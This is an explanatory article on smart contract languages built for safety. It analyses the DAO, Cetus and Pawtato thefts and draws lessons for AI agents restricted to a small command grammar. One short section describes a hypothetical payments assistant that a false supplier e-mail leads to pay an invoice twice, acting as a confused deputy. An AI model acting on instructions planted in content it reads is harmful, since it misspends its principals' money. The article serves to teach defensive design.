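# Smart contract languages designed for safety, and what they teach about constraining AI agents

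## Restricted languages for smart contracts and for AI agents

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many independent computers, called nodes. Each node keeps a copy, and the nodes update the ledger by agreement. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Van Cutsem (2023), in *Exploring the design space of smart contract languages*, compares a smart contract to a vending machine that thousands of computers run together. Someone puts in digital coins and gets another digital asset back.

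Most smart contract programmers use Solidity, an expressive language made for the Ethereum blockchain, with a syntax close to JavaScript's. Other designers have built restricted languages, which leave out features to make programs easier to check. Some of these languages make certain kinds of bugs impossible to write, while others allow a tool to find them before the program runs. Some developers of AI agents (language models that take actions through software tools) have adopted the same idea, and let an agent act only through commands or programs in a small formal language.

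### Contracts, transactions and gas

*The Next 700 Smart Contract Languages* (Sergey, 2021) works through a common teaching example, a crowdfunding campaign. The contract records an owner, a goal, a deadline and the amount each backer gave. Its three functions accept donations before the deadline, pay everything to the owner if the campaign met its goal, and refund a backer if it did not. Each function runs only when a person or another contract calls it.

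A call arrives in a transaction, a signed request that all the nodes process in the same order. A transaction either completes or changes nothing. Otherwise, as Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020) explain in *Resources*, a paper on the contract language Move, an exchange could stop halfway and leave one or both parties with nothing. If a backer asks for a refund before the deadline, for example, the contract's check fails and the nodes discard every change the transaction has made.

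Nodes also need protection against programs that never stop, because every node has to run them. Ethereum limits how long a program can run by metering it in gas, a unit of computational work. *Gas and fees*, the Ethereum project's guide, lists 3 gas for putting a value on the program's working stack, 21,000 for a plain transfer of money, and 22,100 for writing to a new slot in permanent storage. The sender sets a gas limit and pays for the gas used. At 12 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) per unit, the plain transfer costs 0.000252 ether. If a program hits its limit before it finishes, the nodes undo its changes, but the sender still pays because the nodes did the work.

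Undoing a transaction helps only with problems that the program checks for. If a faulty contract pays out too much and then finishes normally, the payment stands. The contract holds money, anyone may call it, and its developers cannot correct it afterwards unless they planned for that. Even a very small mistake can do harm. In Sergey's example, the donation function must add each new gift to the backer's earlier gifts. If the programmer writes "=" instead of "+=", the compiler accepts the program, but a backer who gives twice can reclaim only the second gift.

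### Reentrancy and the DAO

The best-known loss of this kind is the theft of June 17, 2016 from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. The fault, which programmers call reentrancy, occurs when a contract calls outside code before it has finished updating its own records, and the outside code calls back in. On Ethereum, sending money to another contract can also run code in that contract. The DAO paid out first and corrected its records afterwards. When the attacker's contract received a payment, it requested the same payment again, and since The DAO's records still showed the money as owing, the fund paid again. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), a notice that Ethereum's co-founder posted on the day of the theft, described the attacker as "collecting ether many times over in a single transaction". Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) gave an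 early count of more than 2 million ether. The security firm WithSecure (2016) later put the loss at 3.6 million ether, about $53 million at the time and a third of the fund. It also noted that the developers had known of the bug for days, and that one of The DAO's creators had publicly said the fund was not at risk. The rule that failed transactions leave no trace did not help, because the attacker's transactions ran without error.

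The fix is to order two lines of code so that the contract sets the balance to zero before it sends the money. Solidity programmers can do this, but they have to remember to do it in every function that pays anyone. A restricted language can prevent them from writing the lines in the wrong order.

### The ideas behind the restrictions

A language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation a computer can carry out. In practice, it allows loops or recursion (a function calling itself) with no fixed end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program in such a language, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose the crowdfunding contract refunded all its backers in one loop. If the list of backers can grow without limit, nobody can say beforehand how much gas the loop will use, and once the list is long enough, the loop will exceed any gas limit and nobody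 will get a refund. Sergey cites a study in which almost 10% of the functions in Ethereum contracts used an amount of gas that depended on the size of their data or on the state of the blockchain, which Ethereum's own safety advice discourages.

Logicians call a question decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly. The designers of Clarity, a contract language discussed below, call a language decidable if every program in it halts and a tool can fully analyse each program before it runs. If the language requires the programmer to cap the list at, say, 100 backers, the loop runs at most 100 times and a tool can compute the highest possible cost in advance. Gas stops a runaway program partway through its run, whereas a decidable language keeps it off the blockchain. Neither ensures that the refunds go to the right people.

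A resource type is a type whose values a program can move but not copy or silently discard. Solidity contracts usually represent custom assets as ordinary integers, so a program can add the same amount twice or fail to record it. Blackshear and colleagues compare Solidity and Move using a savings bank. In Solidity, the bank keeps a table of customers and amounts, and the programmer must increase the right amount exactly once per deposit. Otherwise the customer may lose the deposit or be able to take other people's money. In Move, the deposit function takes a coin and returns a credit slip, both of which are resources. If the programmer forgets to put the coin somewhere or return a slip, Move rejects the program. The amount on the slip is still an ordinary integer, though, so the programmer can get it wrong.

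The credit slip is also a capability, an unforgeable object that gives its holder permission to do something. Alice can give her slip to Bob, who can then withdraw the money without any change to the bank's code. The Solidity bank uses a list of names instead, so it would need a new function to allow this. Van Cutsem explains that a program in a capability system can get a capability in three ways. It can create the object, receive it when the program itself is created, or get it from another program that already has it. An auditor can therefore trace who could hold a given permission, but the system doesn't prevent a holder from passing it on carelessly.

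A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone else's purpose. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write in a protected system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file in that directory. The file held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate writes made for the user from writes made for itself. Hardy's remedy was capabilities. Instead of naming a file, the user would have to hand over an object that permits writing to it, and this user had none for the billing records.

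### Eight restricted languages

Van Cutsem described a "Cambrian explosion" of new contract languages in the five years to 2023. The eight languages in the table restrict different things. Move and Cadence limit what a program can do with an asset. Scilla and Michelson limit when one contract can call another. Simplicity and Bitcoin Script limit how much a program can compute, Vyper does so in part, and Clarity limits both computation and calls.

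| Language | Blockchain | What it forbids | Bugs that this removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Aptos, Sui | Copying or silently dropping a resource; creating or destroying one outside the module that defines it | Duplicated, lost or counterfeit assets |
| Cadence | Flow | Copying or losing a resource; reaching private objects in another account without a capability | Duplicated or lost assets; access without permission |
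| Vyper | Ethereum and compatible chains | Recursion, loops without a fixed limit, class inheritance, inline assembly | Runaway loops; behaviour hidden in inherited or low-level code |
| Clarity | Stacks | Recursion, unbounded loops, calling back into a contract that is still running | Reentrancy; costs that nobody can bound in advance |
| Michelson | Tezos | State-changing calls to other contracts in mid-execution; values of the wrong type | Reentrancy of the DAO kind; type confusion |
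| Scilla | Zilliqa | Calls to other contracts in mid-execution | Reentrancy of the DAO kind |
| Simplicity | Liquid, since July 2025 | Recursion, unbounded loops, global state | Programs that never end; unpredictable fees; hidden side effects |
| Bitcoin Script | Bitcoin | Loops; large numbers; fifteen instructions switched off in 2010 | Scripts that overload the nodes |

Nothing in the table stops a contract from paying the wrong person, or the wrong amount.

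Scilla shows the drawbacks of restricting a language most directly. Programming-language researchers, including Sergey, designed it for the Zilliqa blockchain with Solidity's flaws in mind. A Scilla contract reacts to incoming messages and must finish its own work before it sends any messages. An attacker who calls back therefore finds the records already up to date, so the DAO theft could not have happened in this form. Sergey acknowledges that some common applications become cumbersome, especially those that fetch data from outside the blockchain and wait for an answer, and that contracts cannot easily share code.

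The design also made a new mistake possible. Scilla has one instruction, "send", that delivers a message along with any money in it, and another, "emit", that only announces an event to outside software. As Blackshear and colleagues point out, a programmer who writes "emit" instead of "send" destroys the money. Scilla programmers have run into this problem. A separate tool that traces the flow of money through a contract can detect such errors, but the language itself does not prevent them.

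Bitcoin Script is the oldest of the eight. It attaches a short program to each sum of bitcoin, and whoever wants to spend the sum must satisfy the program. Many of its present limits date from an emergency in 2010. A flaw allowed scripts to use excessive computing time, so Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, disabled a set of instructions, including those for multiplication and for joining two pieces of data. *The Great Opcode Restoration* (2024) calls the outcome "a long-ongoing source of regret", since developers learned only years later how hard it is to put features back into Bitcoin. Russell and Moik (2026), in *Varops Budget For Script Runtime Constraint*, propose a budget for computational work, similar to Ethereum's gas. A companion proposal, *Restoration of disabled script (Tapleaf 0xC2)*, would use that budget to bring back fifteen instructions and raise the largest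 permitted piece of data from 520 bytes to 4 million. Both are still drafts. If Bitcoin adopted them, it would replace a restriction on what scripts can express with a limit on how much computation they can use.

Simplicity is a rival answer to the same shortage. Russell O'Connor of the Bitcoin company Blockstream published the design in 2017. Blockstream's *Simplicity Launches on Liquid Mainnet* (2025) announced its release on July 31, 2025, on Liquid, a separate network whose tokens represent bitcoin locked on the main Bitcoin network. The language can express any finite function but has no unbounded loops or global state, so a developer can know every possible outcome and fee before a contract runs. Simplicity is hard to write by hand, so most developers would use SimplicityHL, a more readable language that compiles to it. Bitcoin itself still uses Script, but at the launch Blockstream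 named a Bitcoin test network as its next major goal.

*Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network* (Torpey, 2026) reports that attackers took roughly 4,000 bitcoin from Liquid on September 6, 2026. The cause appears to have been a bug that developers introduced into Liquid's node software a week earlier while repairing an older flaw. Nodes running the new version accepted a transaction that created Liquid tokens with no bitcoin behind them, and the attackers exchanged these for real bitcoin through the normal withdrawal route, without stealing a key. The attackers, who called themselves white hats (hackers who break in to expose a weakness), returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept 598.5. By this account, the fault was in the node software, which every program on Liquid depends on, whatever its language. The trusted base of a contract language, meaning all the components that must be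 correct for its guarantees to hold, always includes the node software.

### Agents that act through a grammar

A grammar-constrained agent is an AI agent whose every action must be a valid sentence or program of a formal language. Take a payments assistant for a small business. It reads invoices and e-mails, but it can act only by writing a line in one of three forms:

- `PAY payee amount`
- `BALANCE`
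- `ASK question`

The payee must be a name from a list the owner has saved, the amount must be a number no higher than 500, and the question goes to the owner. The software around the model, called the harness, checks each line against the grammar and either carries it out or rejects it. Some systems also use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing an invalid line by blocking any next piece of text that would break the grammar. More ambitious designs let the agent write whole programs in a restricted language.

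The benefit is the same as for contracts. The assistant cannot change a password or delete a file, however badly it misreads its instructions, because its language cannot express those actions. But it can still write a valid line that does harm. If a supplier on the list sends an e-mail falsely claiming that an invoice is unpaid, the assistant may write a `PAY` line and pay the invoice a second time. This is another example of a confused deputy, because the supplier has no access to the account and exploits the assistant's.

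### Where a restriction can fail

A restricted language's guarantee holds only if six other things are also right, some of them well outside the language.

- The verifier may accept a program it should reject. This is the component that inspects a program and turns it away if it breaks the language's rules. Move's verifier checks bytecode, the low-level form in which the blockchain stores programs, because an attacker can write bytecode by hand and never use the compiler. That puts a great deal of weight on one component. Blackshear and colleagues proved that Move conserves resources, but they did so for a version of the language that makes its checks while the program runs, and left a formal treatment of the verifier to later work. In the payments assistant, the verifier is whatever code compares each line with the grammar.

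- The compiler or the runtime may be faulty. A compiler translates a program into the form that the machine runs, and the runtime executes it after acceptance. Either can turn a correct program into a wrong action. Even a language as small as Bitcoin Script needs a runtime, and Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reported a flaw in the one that most Bitcoin nodes use. In versions after 0.14.0, which came out in 2017, and before 29.0, a specially crafted block of transactions could make a node read memory that it had already released, and crash. The assistant's harness is a runtime too. If it misreads the decimal point in a valid `PAY` line, the grammar is no protection.

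- A library may contain the bug. Programmers build on shared code, and an error there reaches every program that relies on it. The language's guarantee may not extend to what the library does. Van Cutsem mentions Move programmers who, while porting code from Solidity, brought back integer arithmetic that can overflow, which means that a result too large for its storage space comes out as a wrong, often much smaller, number.

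- Someone may grant a permission too widely. It can be impossible to forge a capability and still easy to get one, if a public function gives it to every caller. The assistant has the same weakness if its list of payees fills up automatically with everyone who has ever sent an invoice.

- The program may call outside code. The DAO's records were sound before each payment, and the damage came from what another contract did while The DAO was waiting. An agent makes such a call whenever it uses a web service or opens a document that somebody else wrote. Bitcoin Optech makes a related point about Simplicity: developers can prove things about the program, but they still need care in designing any protocol that relies on more than Bitcoin's own spending conditions.

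- The specification may be wrong or incomplete. This is the formal statement of what a program should do, against which a person or a tool checks it. Sergey gives three properties for the crowdfunding contract: no money leaves early, the record of each backer's donations survives, and if the campaign fails each backer can recover the whole amount exactly once. A tool that checked only for money leaving early would pass the version that overwrites a backer's first gift, and its proof would be valid. In the assistant's case, a limit of 500 on each payment still permits forty payments in an afternoon.

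## The Cetus theft on Sui: an arithmetic error that Move's types did not cover

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. Cetus wrote its contracts in Move, a language whose types treat money as an object that programs cannot copy or lose. Without copying or forging any coins, the attacker exploited a fault in a short shared-library function that checked whether a number was too large.

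### What Move's types guarantee

In the design that Blackshear and colleagues described in 2020, a type either was a resource or was not. Move has since split that choice into four permissions, called abilities, which a programmer lists when defining a type:

- `copy` lets a program duplicate a value.
- `drop` lets a program discard it.
- `key` lets the blockchain store it as an object with its own identifier.
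- `store` lets a program place it inside another stored object.

A type has no abilities unless the programmer grants them. *Abilities*, a chapter of the Move Book, the language's online manual, calls this design "deny by default". An ordinary number has `copy` and `drop`, while a coin has neither. Putting the coin in a container does not make it copyable, because a type can have `copy` only if everything inside it does. A value with no abilities cannot be stored either. Move programmers call it a hot potato, because whoever receives it must pass it on until it reaches a function that can take it apart. Exchanges use hot potatoes as receipts for loans that last a single transaction.

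Move programmers group types and functions into modules. Only the module that defines a type can create a value of that type, take it apart, or read and change its fields, and Move's bytecode verifier enforces these restrictions. The Move Book's *Custom Types with Struct* notes that programmers cannot make a field public, so other code has to use the functions the module offers. Sui developers rely on the same restrictions when they use objects as capabilities.

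Blackshear and colleagues call the result resource safety, which means that only a resource's own module can create or destroy it during a transaction.

This rules out several expensive mistakes. A program cannot spend a coin twice, because the first payment moves the coin out of its variable and Move rejects any second use. It also cannot lose a coin by overwriting the variable that holds it, and no outside module can counterfeit the coin. Contracts on Sui also avoid the kind of reentrancy used to steal from The DAO. OpenZeppelin's *Critical Bug Patterns in Sui Move* points out that they have no dynamic dispatch, so a contract cannot pick the code it calls while it is running. Paying someone therefore does not run the recipient's code.

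Resource safety does not cover a module's own arithmetic. Blackshear and colleagues imagine a version of their savings bank whose deposit function begins with the line `let amt = 7`. The bank would credit every customer with 7, whatever they had paid in, and Move would accept the program. They leave it to the module's author to define the right rules for its assets and implement them correctly. Once the author has done so, no outside code can break those rules.

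Auditors have found the same limit in practice. Esau writes in *Top 10 Most Common Bugs In Your Aptos Move Contract* that Move completely eliminates some classes of bugs, but that the audit firm Zellic keeps finding others, including arithmetic errors, missing access checks and flawed business logic. Esau also warns that custom-sized numbers may overflow differently from Move's built-in ones.

### Why the exchange computes the deposit

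Cetus runs pools that each hold two kinds of token. Traders swap one token for the other, and the pool's contract sets the price. Liquidity providers deposit the tokens in return for a share of the trading fees.

On Cetus, a provider chooses a price range, and the deposit is used only for trades within that range. The contract records the deposit as a liquidity position, which consists mainly of the range and a number called the liquidity. The larger the number, the more trading the position can support and the more tokens the provider can later withdraw.

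To open a position, a user requests an amount of liquidity and the contract calculates how many tokens to charge. The contract has to calculate this itself because the deposit depends on the chosen range and the pool's price when the transaction runs. When the user closes the position, the contract does the calculation in reverse and pays out tokens. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) explains that the two calculations must agree. If the contract charges too little for a large amount of liquidity, the user can withdraw tokens that belong to other people.

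For a position that needs only one of the two tokens, the deposit is:

deposit = L × (s₁ − s₀) × 2⁶⁴ ÷ (s₀ × s₁)

L is the liquidity, and s₀ and s₁ stand for the square roots of the lowest and highest prices in the range. Move has only whole numbers, so the contract stores each square root multiplied by 2⁶⁴, which keeps enough of the digits after the decimal point. The 2⁶⁴ in the formula corrects for that scaling.

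### A check with the wrong bound

To multiply a number by a power of two, computers usually shift its binary digits to the left. Cetus's code did this for the 2⁶⁴ in the formula, and Move's protection against overflow does not cover shifts.

That protection is otherwise broad. Move aborts the transaction if an addition or multiplication gives a result too large for its type, or if a program converts a number to a type too small to hold it. The Move Book's *Primitive Types* calls this a "deliberate safety feature", meant to prevent bugs such as "a check that passes because a value quietly became small". But according to the Move Book's *Integers*, a left shift aborts only if the number of places to shift is too large. If the shift pushes digits off the left-hand end, the program continues with the digits that remain.

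Programmers who want a safe shift therefore have to write their own check. Cetus used `checked_shlw` ("checked shift left by one 64-bit word"), a function from the open-source library integer-mate.

Eight-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, can illustrate the error. Suppose a contract multiplies a number by 4 by shifting its binary digits two places to the left. This is safe for any number below 64, because its two leftmost digits are zeros. But 65 is 01000001, and four times 65 is 260, or 100000100, which has nine digits. The leading 1 drops off, leaving 00000100, which is 4.

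A correct check would reject every number from 64 upwards. The check in integer-mate, scaled down to eight bits, rejects only numbers above 192:

| Number | Four times the number | Result of the 8-bit shift | Correct check | Check with Cetus's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 252 | 252 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 65 | 260 | 4 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 192 | 768 | 0 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 193 | 772 | 4 | Rejects | Rejects |

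If the contract then divides by 5 and rounds up to get the deposit, a user whose request produces the number 65 should pay 52, but the contract charges 1.

The real function shifted 256-bit numbers by 64 places, so the safe limit was 2¹⁹², but the library compared the number with 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹². The real check rejected roughly one in 18 quintillion unsafe numbers, compared with about a third for the toy check.

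The wrong bound is the number whose top 64 binary digits are all 1 and the rest are 0. *Inside The $223M Cetus Exploit* (MoveJay, 2025) gives two correct ways to write the check. One rejects any number that is at least 2¹⁹², and the other uses a mask of 64 ones to test whether any of the top 64 digits is 1. The library's code seems to mix the two, since it built the mask but then tested whether the number was larger than the mask.

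### A very large position for one unit

*$200M Cetus AMM Hack*, an analysis by the security firm Dedaub, gives the numbers from one of the attacker's transactions. The position covered a price range about 2% wide. The attacker set its liquidity to 10,365,647,984,364,446,732,462,244,378,333,008, or about 10³⁴, so that the multiplication before the shift would produce a number just above 2¹⁹². The check failed to catch this. The shift then removed the leading binary digit and left a very small remainder, so the contract required a deposit of only one unit of the token.

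With the same numbers, the formula gives a true deposit of about 3 × 10²⁵ units. Cetus's function returned the deposit as a 64-bit number, which can be at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so Move would have aborted the transaction if the correct figure had reached that step. The figure that reached it was 1, so Move did not abort. Move would also have stopped the transaction if the code had multiplied by 2⁶⁴ with the ordinary multiplication operator instead of shifting.

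After recording the position, the contract treated the liquidity as paid for and let the attacker withdraw the pool's real tokens against it. Dedaub puts the profit from this example at about 5.7 million SUI, the blockchain's own currency. The attacker exploited the same error on many other pools.

Cetus disclosed that an incorrect overflow check had let the attacker add a very large amount of liquidity for very few tokens. Some people on social media had blamed a different arithmetic error, a check on 64-bit numbers that an earlier audit had flagged. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reports that Cetus denied this.

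### Which of Move's guarantees held

All of Move's guarantees about assets held during the theft:

- Nobody duplicated a token. The tokens that the attacker withdrew were ones that other users had deposited.
- No token disappeared. The attacker ended up with what the pools lost.
- Nobody created a token outside the module that defines it. Cetus's error could not produce a single counterfeit dollar token, because Cetus's modules had no power to make one.
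- No outside code opened a pool or a position. Cetus's own module created the attacker's position and wrote the liquidity figure into it.
- Additions, multiplications and conversions would still have aborted on overflow, and the shift behaved as the manual says it does.

Cetus's code failed to enforce its own rule that a position's liquidity must match the tokens paid for it. The liquidity figure is an ordinary integer, and Move's type system does not connect it to a quantity of coins. This is a much less obvious form of the `let amt = 7` problem. Resource safety did limit the damage to tokens that Cetus held, but those holdings were large.

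Sui's developers concluded that the cause was a bug in Cetus's maths, not a vulnerability in Sui or Move, according to CoinGape's *Sui Reveals Cause Of Cetus Hack, Commits $10M To Boost Network's Security*. That is accurate, and Dedaub adds that languages with checked arithmetic normally let shifts drop digits. Still, Move's designers chose to make every other operation abort on overflow, so a programmer used to that protection has less reason to suspect shifts. MoveJay draws the broader lesson that security comes from engineering discipline and "is not a property of a language". The evidence supports the narrower claim that Move secured the properties its designers had built into the types, which did not include the correct price of a liquidity position.

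### The audits and the shared library

According to Dedaub, the audit firm OtterSec found a very similar flaw in Cetus's code in early 2023, two years before the theft. OtterSec was reviewing a version for Aptos, another blockchain that uses Move. Aptos had no built-in 256-bit numbers at the time, so the developers wrote their own, with a shift that did not check for lost digits. OtterSec warned that this could lead to "an incorrect calculation of the value" and recommended a checked shift. The developers added one, which solved the problem.

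A couple of months later, Cetus moved the code to Sui, which has 256-bit numbers built in. The new version of `checked_shlw` contained the wrong bound. OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version and missed the error. The line that called the function now looked as OtterSec had recommended, so an auditor would have had to open the function and work out the constant to see that, despite its name, it did not check for overflow correctly.

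A third firm, Zellic, carried out the most recent review of Cetus, from March 12 to April 8, 2025. *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), the report on that review, is dated April 11, less than six weeks before the theft. It lists three findings, all rated "informational", the lowest grade. Zellic later told the website Rekt, for its article *Cetus*, that the audit's scope had not included integer-mate, the library that handled the exchange's arithmetic.

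Cetus admitted that repeated audits and the library's wide use by other developers had given it false confidence. They "gave us a sense that we had done enough", it said in a statement quoted in Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*. The library's wide use had also spread the error. The security firm Verichains scanned the whole Sui blockchain for the same function, and *Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug* names three more exchanges that had it, which together held about $25 million. Kriya and FlowX had by then repaired their contracts. Turbos had the function but didn't use it, so it would have become dangerous only if a later change had called it.

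Hacken, another security firm, found that a function in the same library for multiplying and then shifting could also lose leading digits without warning. The library's maintainers have since deprecated it, but Hacken cautions that other projects had already copied the code.

Sui developers now have safer tools, but two functions named `checked_shl` behave differently. Sui's *Module std::u8*, in the standard library documentation, lists `lossless_shl`, which rejects any shift that would lose a digit. It also lists `checked_shl`, which checks only the number of places shifted and would turn 65 into 4 without an error. OpenZeppelin, which maintains widely used contract libraries, has released a maths library for Sui in response to the theft, and its `checked_shl` does guard against overflow.

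Developers can also use the Sui Prover to prove mathematically that a low-level function meets its specification. For `checked_shlw`, the specification could be a single line requiring the function either to report an overflow or to return exactly 2⁶⁴ times its input. No such proof could succeed for the faulty version. Sui presents the tool as a complement to audits, and someone still has to decide which functions are worth verifying.

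### The validators' freeze

Cetus shut down its main pools within 30 minutes, but the attacker had already taken the $223 million. The attacker converted about $60 million of it and moved it to Ethereum, where Sui had no control over it. About $162 million remained in two accounts on Sui.

The Block reports that Sui's validators, the nodes that approve transactions, began refusing the attacker's transactions within an hour and 20 minutes of the attack. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the SUI that it and its supporters have locked up. A transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a little over a third can block it. According to The Block, the two accounts were effectively frozen once validators with more than 33% of the stake were refusing the attacker's transactions.

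Validators froze the stolen funds using a deny list, a file on each validator's computer that names addresses to ignore. *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* quotes the commentator 0x_Todd, who pointed out that each of Sui's 113 validators can in theory edit its own list, but in practice most automatically adopt the one that Sui's developers publish. In the same article, Haotian objected that nobody had set out what counts as stolen money or who decides, and asked whose account would be next. Haotian also conceded that few users under attack would want a blockchain that does nothing.

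The freeze kept the attacker from moving the money but did not return it. On Sui, an account's funds normally move only with its owner's signature, which the attacker was not going to provide, so Cetus asked for a change to the blockchain's own software. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes an upgrade that let a chosen address act as each of the attacker's two accounts, for one transaction specified in advance. This was the only step in the incident that overrode Sui's ownership rules, and the validators did it deliberately, in software beneath Move.

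Validators with 90.9% of the stake, excluding the Foundation's own, voted in favour. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compared the decision to the vote after the DAO theft, which split the Ethereum community. The money went into a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the Foundation and OtterSec held two each.

That left the $60 million that had reached Ethereum. Cetus put in $7 million of its own, borrowed $30 million from the Foundation, and reopened on June 8, 2025. According to The Defiant's *Cetus Protocol Relaunches, Restores Over 50% TVL After $220 Million Exploit*, Cetus aimed to repay liquidity providers between 85% and 99% of their losses, partly in cash and partly in tokens they would receive later.

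## The Pawtato theft on Sui: a permission that anyone could obtain

The Cetus attacker needed no special permission, because anyone may open a position on an exchange. Eight months later, another attacker on Sui obtained administrator rights over Pawtato Finance, a game with tradable tokens, and used them to mint the game's resource tokens at will. Pawtato disclosed the theft on January 28, 2026. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #8* traces it to a function that required proof of authority but accepted as proof an object that Sui gives to every developer who publishes a program.

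### How Sui programs grant authority

Most smart contracts check who is calling before allowing an action. On Ethereum, a function can read its caller's address and compare it with the administrator's. Programs on Sui can do this too, but the usual advice is to make the function require a capability as an argument.

The Move Book's *Pattern*, a chapter on capabilities, shows two versions of a function that creates user accounts and that only the administrator may call. One version compares the sender's address with a fixed address and aborts if they differ. The other has no such check but lists `_: &AdminCap` among its parameters, so nobody can make a valid call without an `AdminCap` object. The program's author defined the `AdminCap` type to represent administrator rights. The `&` means that the function only borrows the object, so the administrator keeps it. The underscore means that the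 function never reads the object, which contains only an identifier.

This works because of two rules. First, when a transaction uses an object that belongs to an account, Sui checks that the sender owns it, so nobody can present another person's capability. Second, only the module that defines a type can create values of that type, which is the same rule that prevents counterfeit coins. An attacker can write a module with its own `AdminCap`, but Move treats it as an unrelated type, because a type's full name includes its module and the address of its package (the bundle of modules that a developer publishes together).

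In the example in Sui's developer guide *Capability Pattern*, a function called `init` runs once, when the developer publishes the package, and sends the developer the first capability, an `AdminCap`. Anyone who holds an `AdminCap` can then create another for a colleague. Every administrator's authority therefore traces back to the developer through people who were entitled to pass it on. But if a function that creates capabilities accepts the wrong evidence of a caller's authority, a stranger can get a genuine capability.

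Capabilities have practical advantages over address checks, according to the Move Book. A function's signature includes the capability it requires, so a developer has no separate check to forget. An administrator can hand over the role by transferring the capability object, whereas changing a fixed address requires upgrading the package. The author can also prevent such transfers by leaving out the `store` ability. Address checks can be simpler when several people jointly control the administrator's account. TACIT, discussed later, uses types to track the capabilities of AI agents.

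### A check that every developer could pass

Pawtato's function `create_new_admin_cap` created an administrator capability and sent it to any address the caller chose. To restrict who could call it, the function required an `UpgradeCap`.

The `UpgradeCap` type belongs to Sui's standard framework, not to Pawtato. Whenever a developer publishes a package, Sui creates an `UpgradeCap` that allows its holder to publish new versions of that package. The `UpgradeCap` for Pawtato's package would have been reasonable evidence that the caller ran Pawtato, but the function accepted one for any package. Anyone could publish a trivial package for a fraction of a cent and use the resulting `UpgradeCap` to become a Pawtato administrator.

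Each `UpgradeCap` records the package it belongs to, and Sui's framework includes a function for reading that record. Pawtato's code never called that function. It took an `UpgradeCap` as a parameter, which looked like a check, but it did not use the parameter.

A function can safely ignore a parameter if the parameter's type is enough to prove that the caller has permission. The Move Book's `AdminCap` function also ignores its parameter, but only the program's own module can create an `AdminCap`. The type `UpgradeCap` proves only that the caller has published something, so the function has to check the object's contents to determine what was published.

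Another capability in Sui's framework avoids this problem by putting the missing information in the type. A `TreasuryCap` lets its holder mint a currency, and its type names the currency, so a function that requires a `TreasuryCap<GOLD>` rejects a `TreasuryCap<SILVER>` without any further check.

Pawtato had deployed its package without verified source code, so OpenZeppelin reconstructed the function from its bytecode. To test the reconstruction, its researchers deployed two versions, one with the missing check and one without, and compared their bytecode. The version with the check immediately loads the `UpgradeCap` and compares its package with the expected one, while the version without it never reads the `UpgradeCap`. Pawtato's bytecode matched the unchecked version exactly. This is strong evidence of what the function did, though it doesn't show why the developers left out the check.

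### From a false administrator to worthless tokens

The administrator capability did not itself allow anyone to mint tokens. The attacker had to go through three functions:

1. `create_new_admin_cap` accepted the attacker's unrelated `UpgradeCap` and issued a `NewAdminCap`.
2. `create_and_transfer_pawtato_package_cap` accepted the `NewAdminCap` and issued a `PawtatoPackageCap`.
3. `mint_reward` accepted the `PawtatoPackageCap` and minted game resources. The caller chose the token, the amount and the recipient.

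The attacker called `mint_reward` repeatedly for several resource tokens, then used the new tokens to drain the pools where people traded them. The tokens' value fell to zero. OpenZeppelin gives no dollar figure for the loss.

The theft did not break Move's rules against counterfeiting, because Pawtato's own code minted the tokens. The last two functions each required a type that only Pawtato's package could create, so an auditor who read either one alone would have had no reason to object. OpenZeppelin therefore advises auditors to trace a chain of capabilities back to its root.

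The theft also shows a limit of capabilities, which Hardy proposed as a remedy for the confused deputy. Some program has to create them, and the attacker got Pawtato's package, which had that authority, to create one for an outsider.

OpenZeppelin describes two fixes. Pawtato could have required a capability type of its own, which needs no further check. Or it could have kept the `UpgradeCap` and added one assertion that the `UpgradeCap` belonged to Pawtato's package. The first fix is safer because it doesn't depend on a developer remembering to add the assertion.

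Auditors had already seen this mistake. The *Move Vulnerability Database*, Maverick Security Research's index of findings from public audits, includes one that MoveBit reported in February 2024 about Dola, another project on Sui. Dola's function for activating its governance system accepted an `UpgradeCap` from any module. MoveBit rated the flaw "high", the second most serious grade. Earlier, in October 2022, OtterSec reported that anyone could create a "meter" in Argo, a project on Aptos, and claim the capability that came with it. The new capability's identifier could match an existing capability's, so an attacker could in effect forge someone else's.

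The index classifies 73 of its 1,141 findings, or about 6%, as access control failures. These include 13 of the 81 findings that auditors rated critical, or about 16%. The figures cover only published audits, so they do not measure how common such flaws are in Move programs generally.

### Related findings from audits

OpenZeppelin describes three patterns that resemble Pawtato's mistake in its collection of bugs from Sui audits. In each, the code compiles and passes basic tests, and the problem appears only when someone deliberately supplies an unexpected argument or calls a function from outside. The examples below come from audits, not thefts.

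Move programmers can define a type with a blank to fill in, called a type parameter. `Pool<BTC>` is then a pool that holds only bitcoin tokens, and `Pool<USDC>` one that holds only USDC, a token worth a dollar. Navi, a lending platform, had a withdrawal function that took a pool and a number identifying the asset, but didn't check that the two matched. A user could pass the bitcoin pool with the number for USDC and receive bitcoin tokens, while Navi's records showed a withdrawal of USDC. OtterSec reported the missing check in June 2023 and rated it critical, according to Maverick Security Research's *Critical Findings*. Maverick's *High Findings* records that MoveBit reported it a month later and rated it high. One repair is to remove the number and have the function work out the asset from the pool's type, so that users can't supply a mismatched pair.

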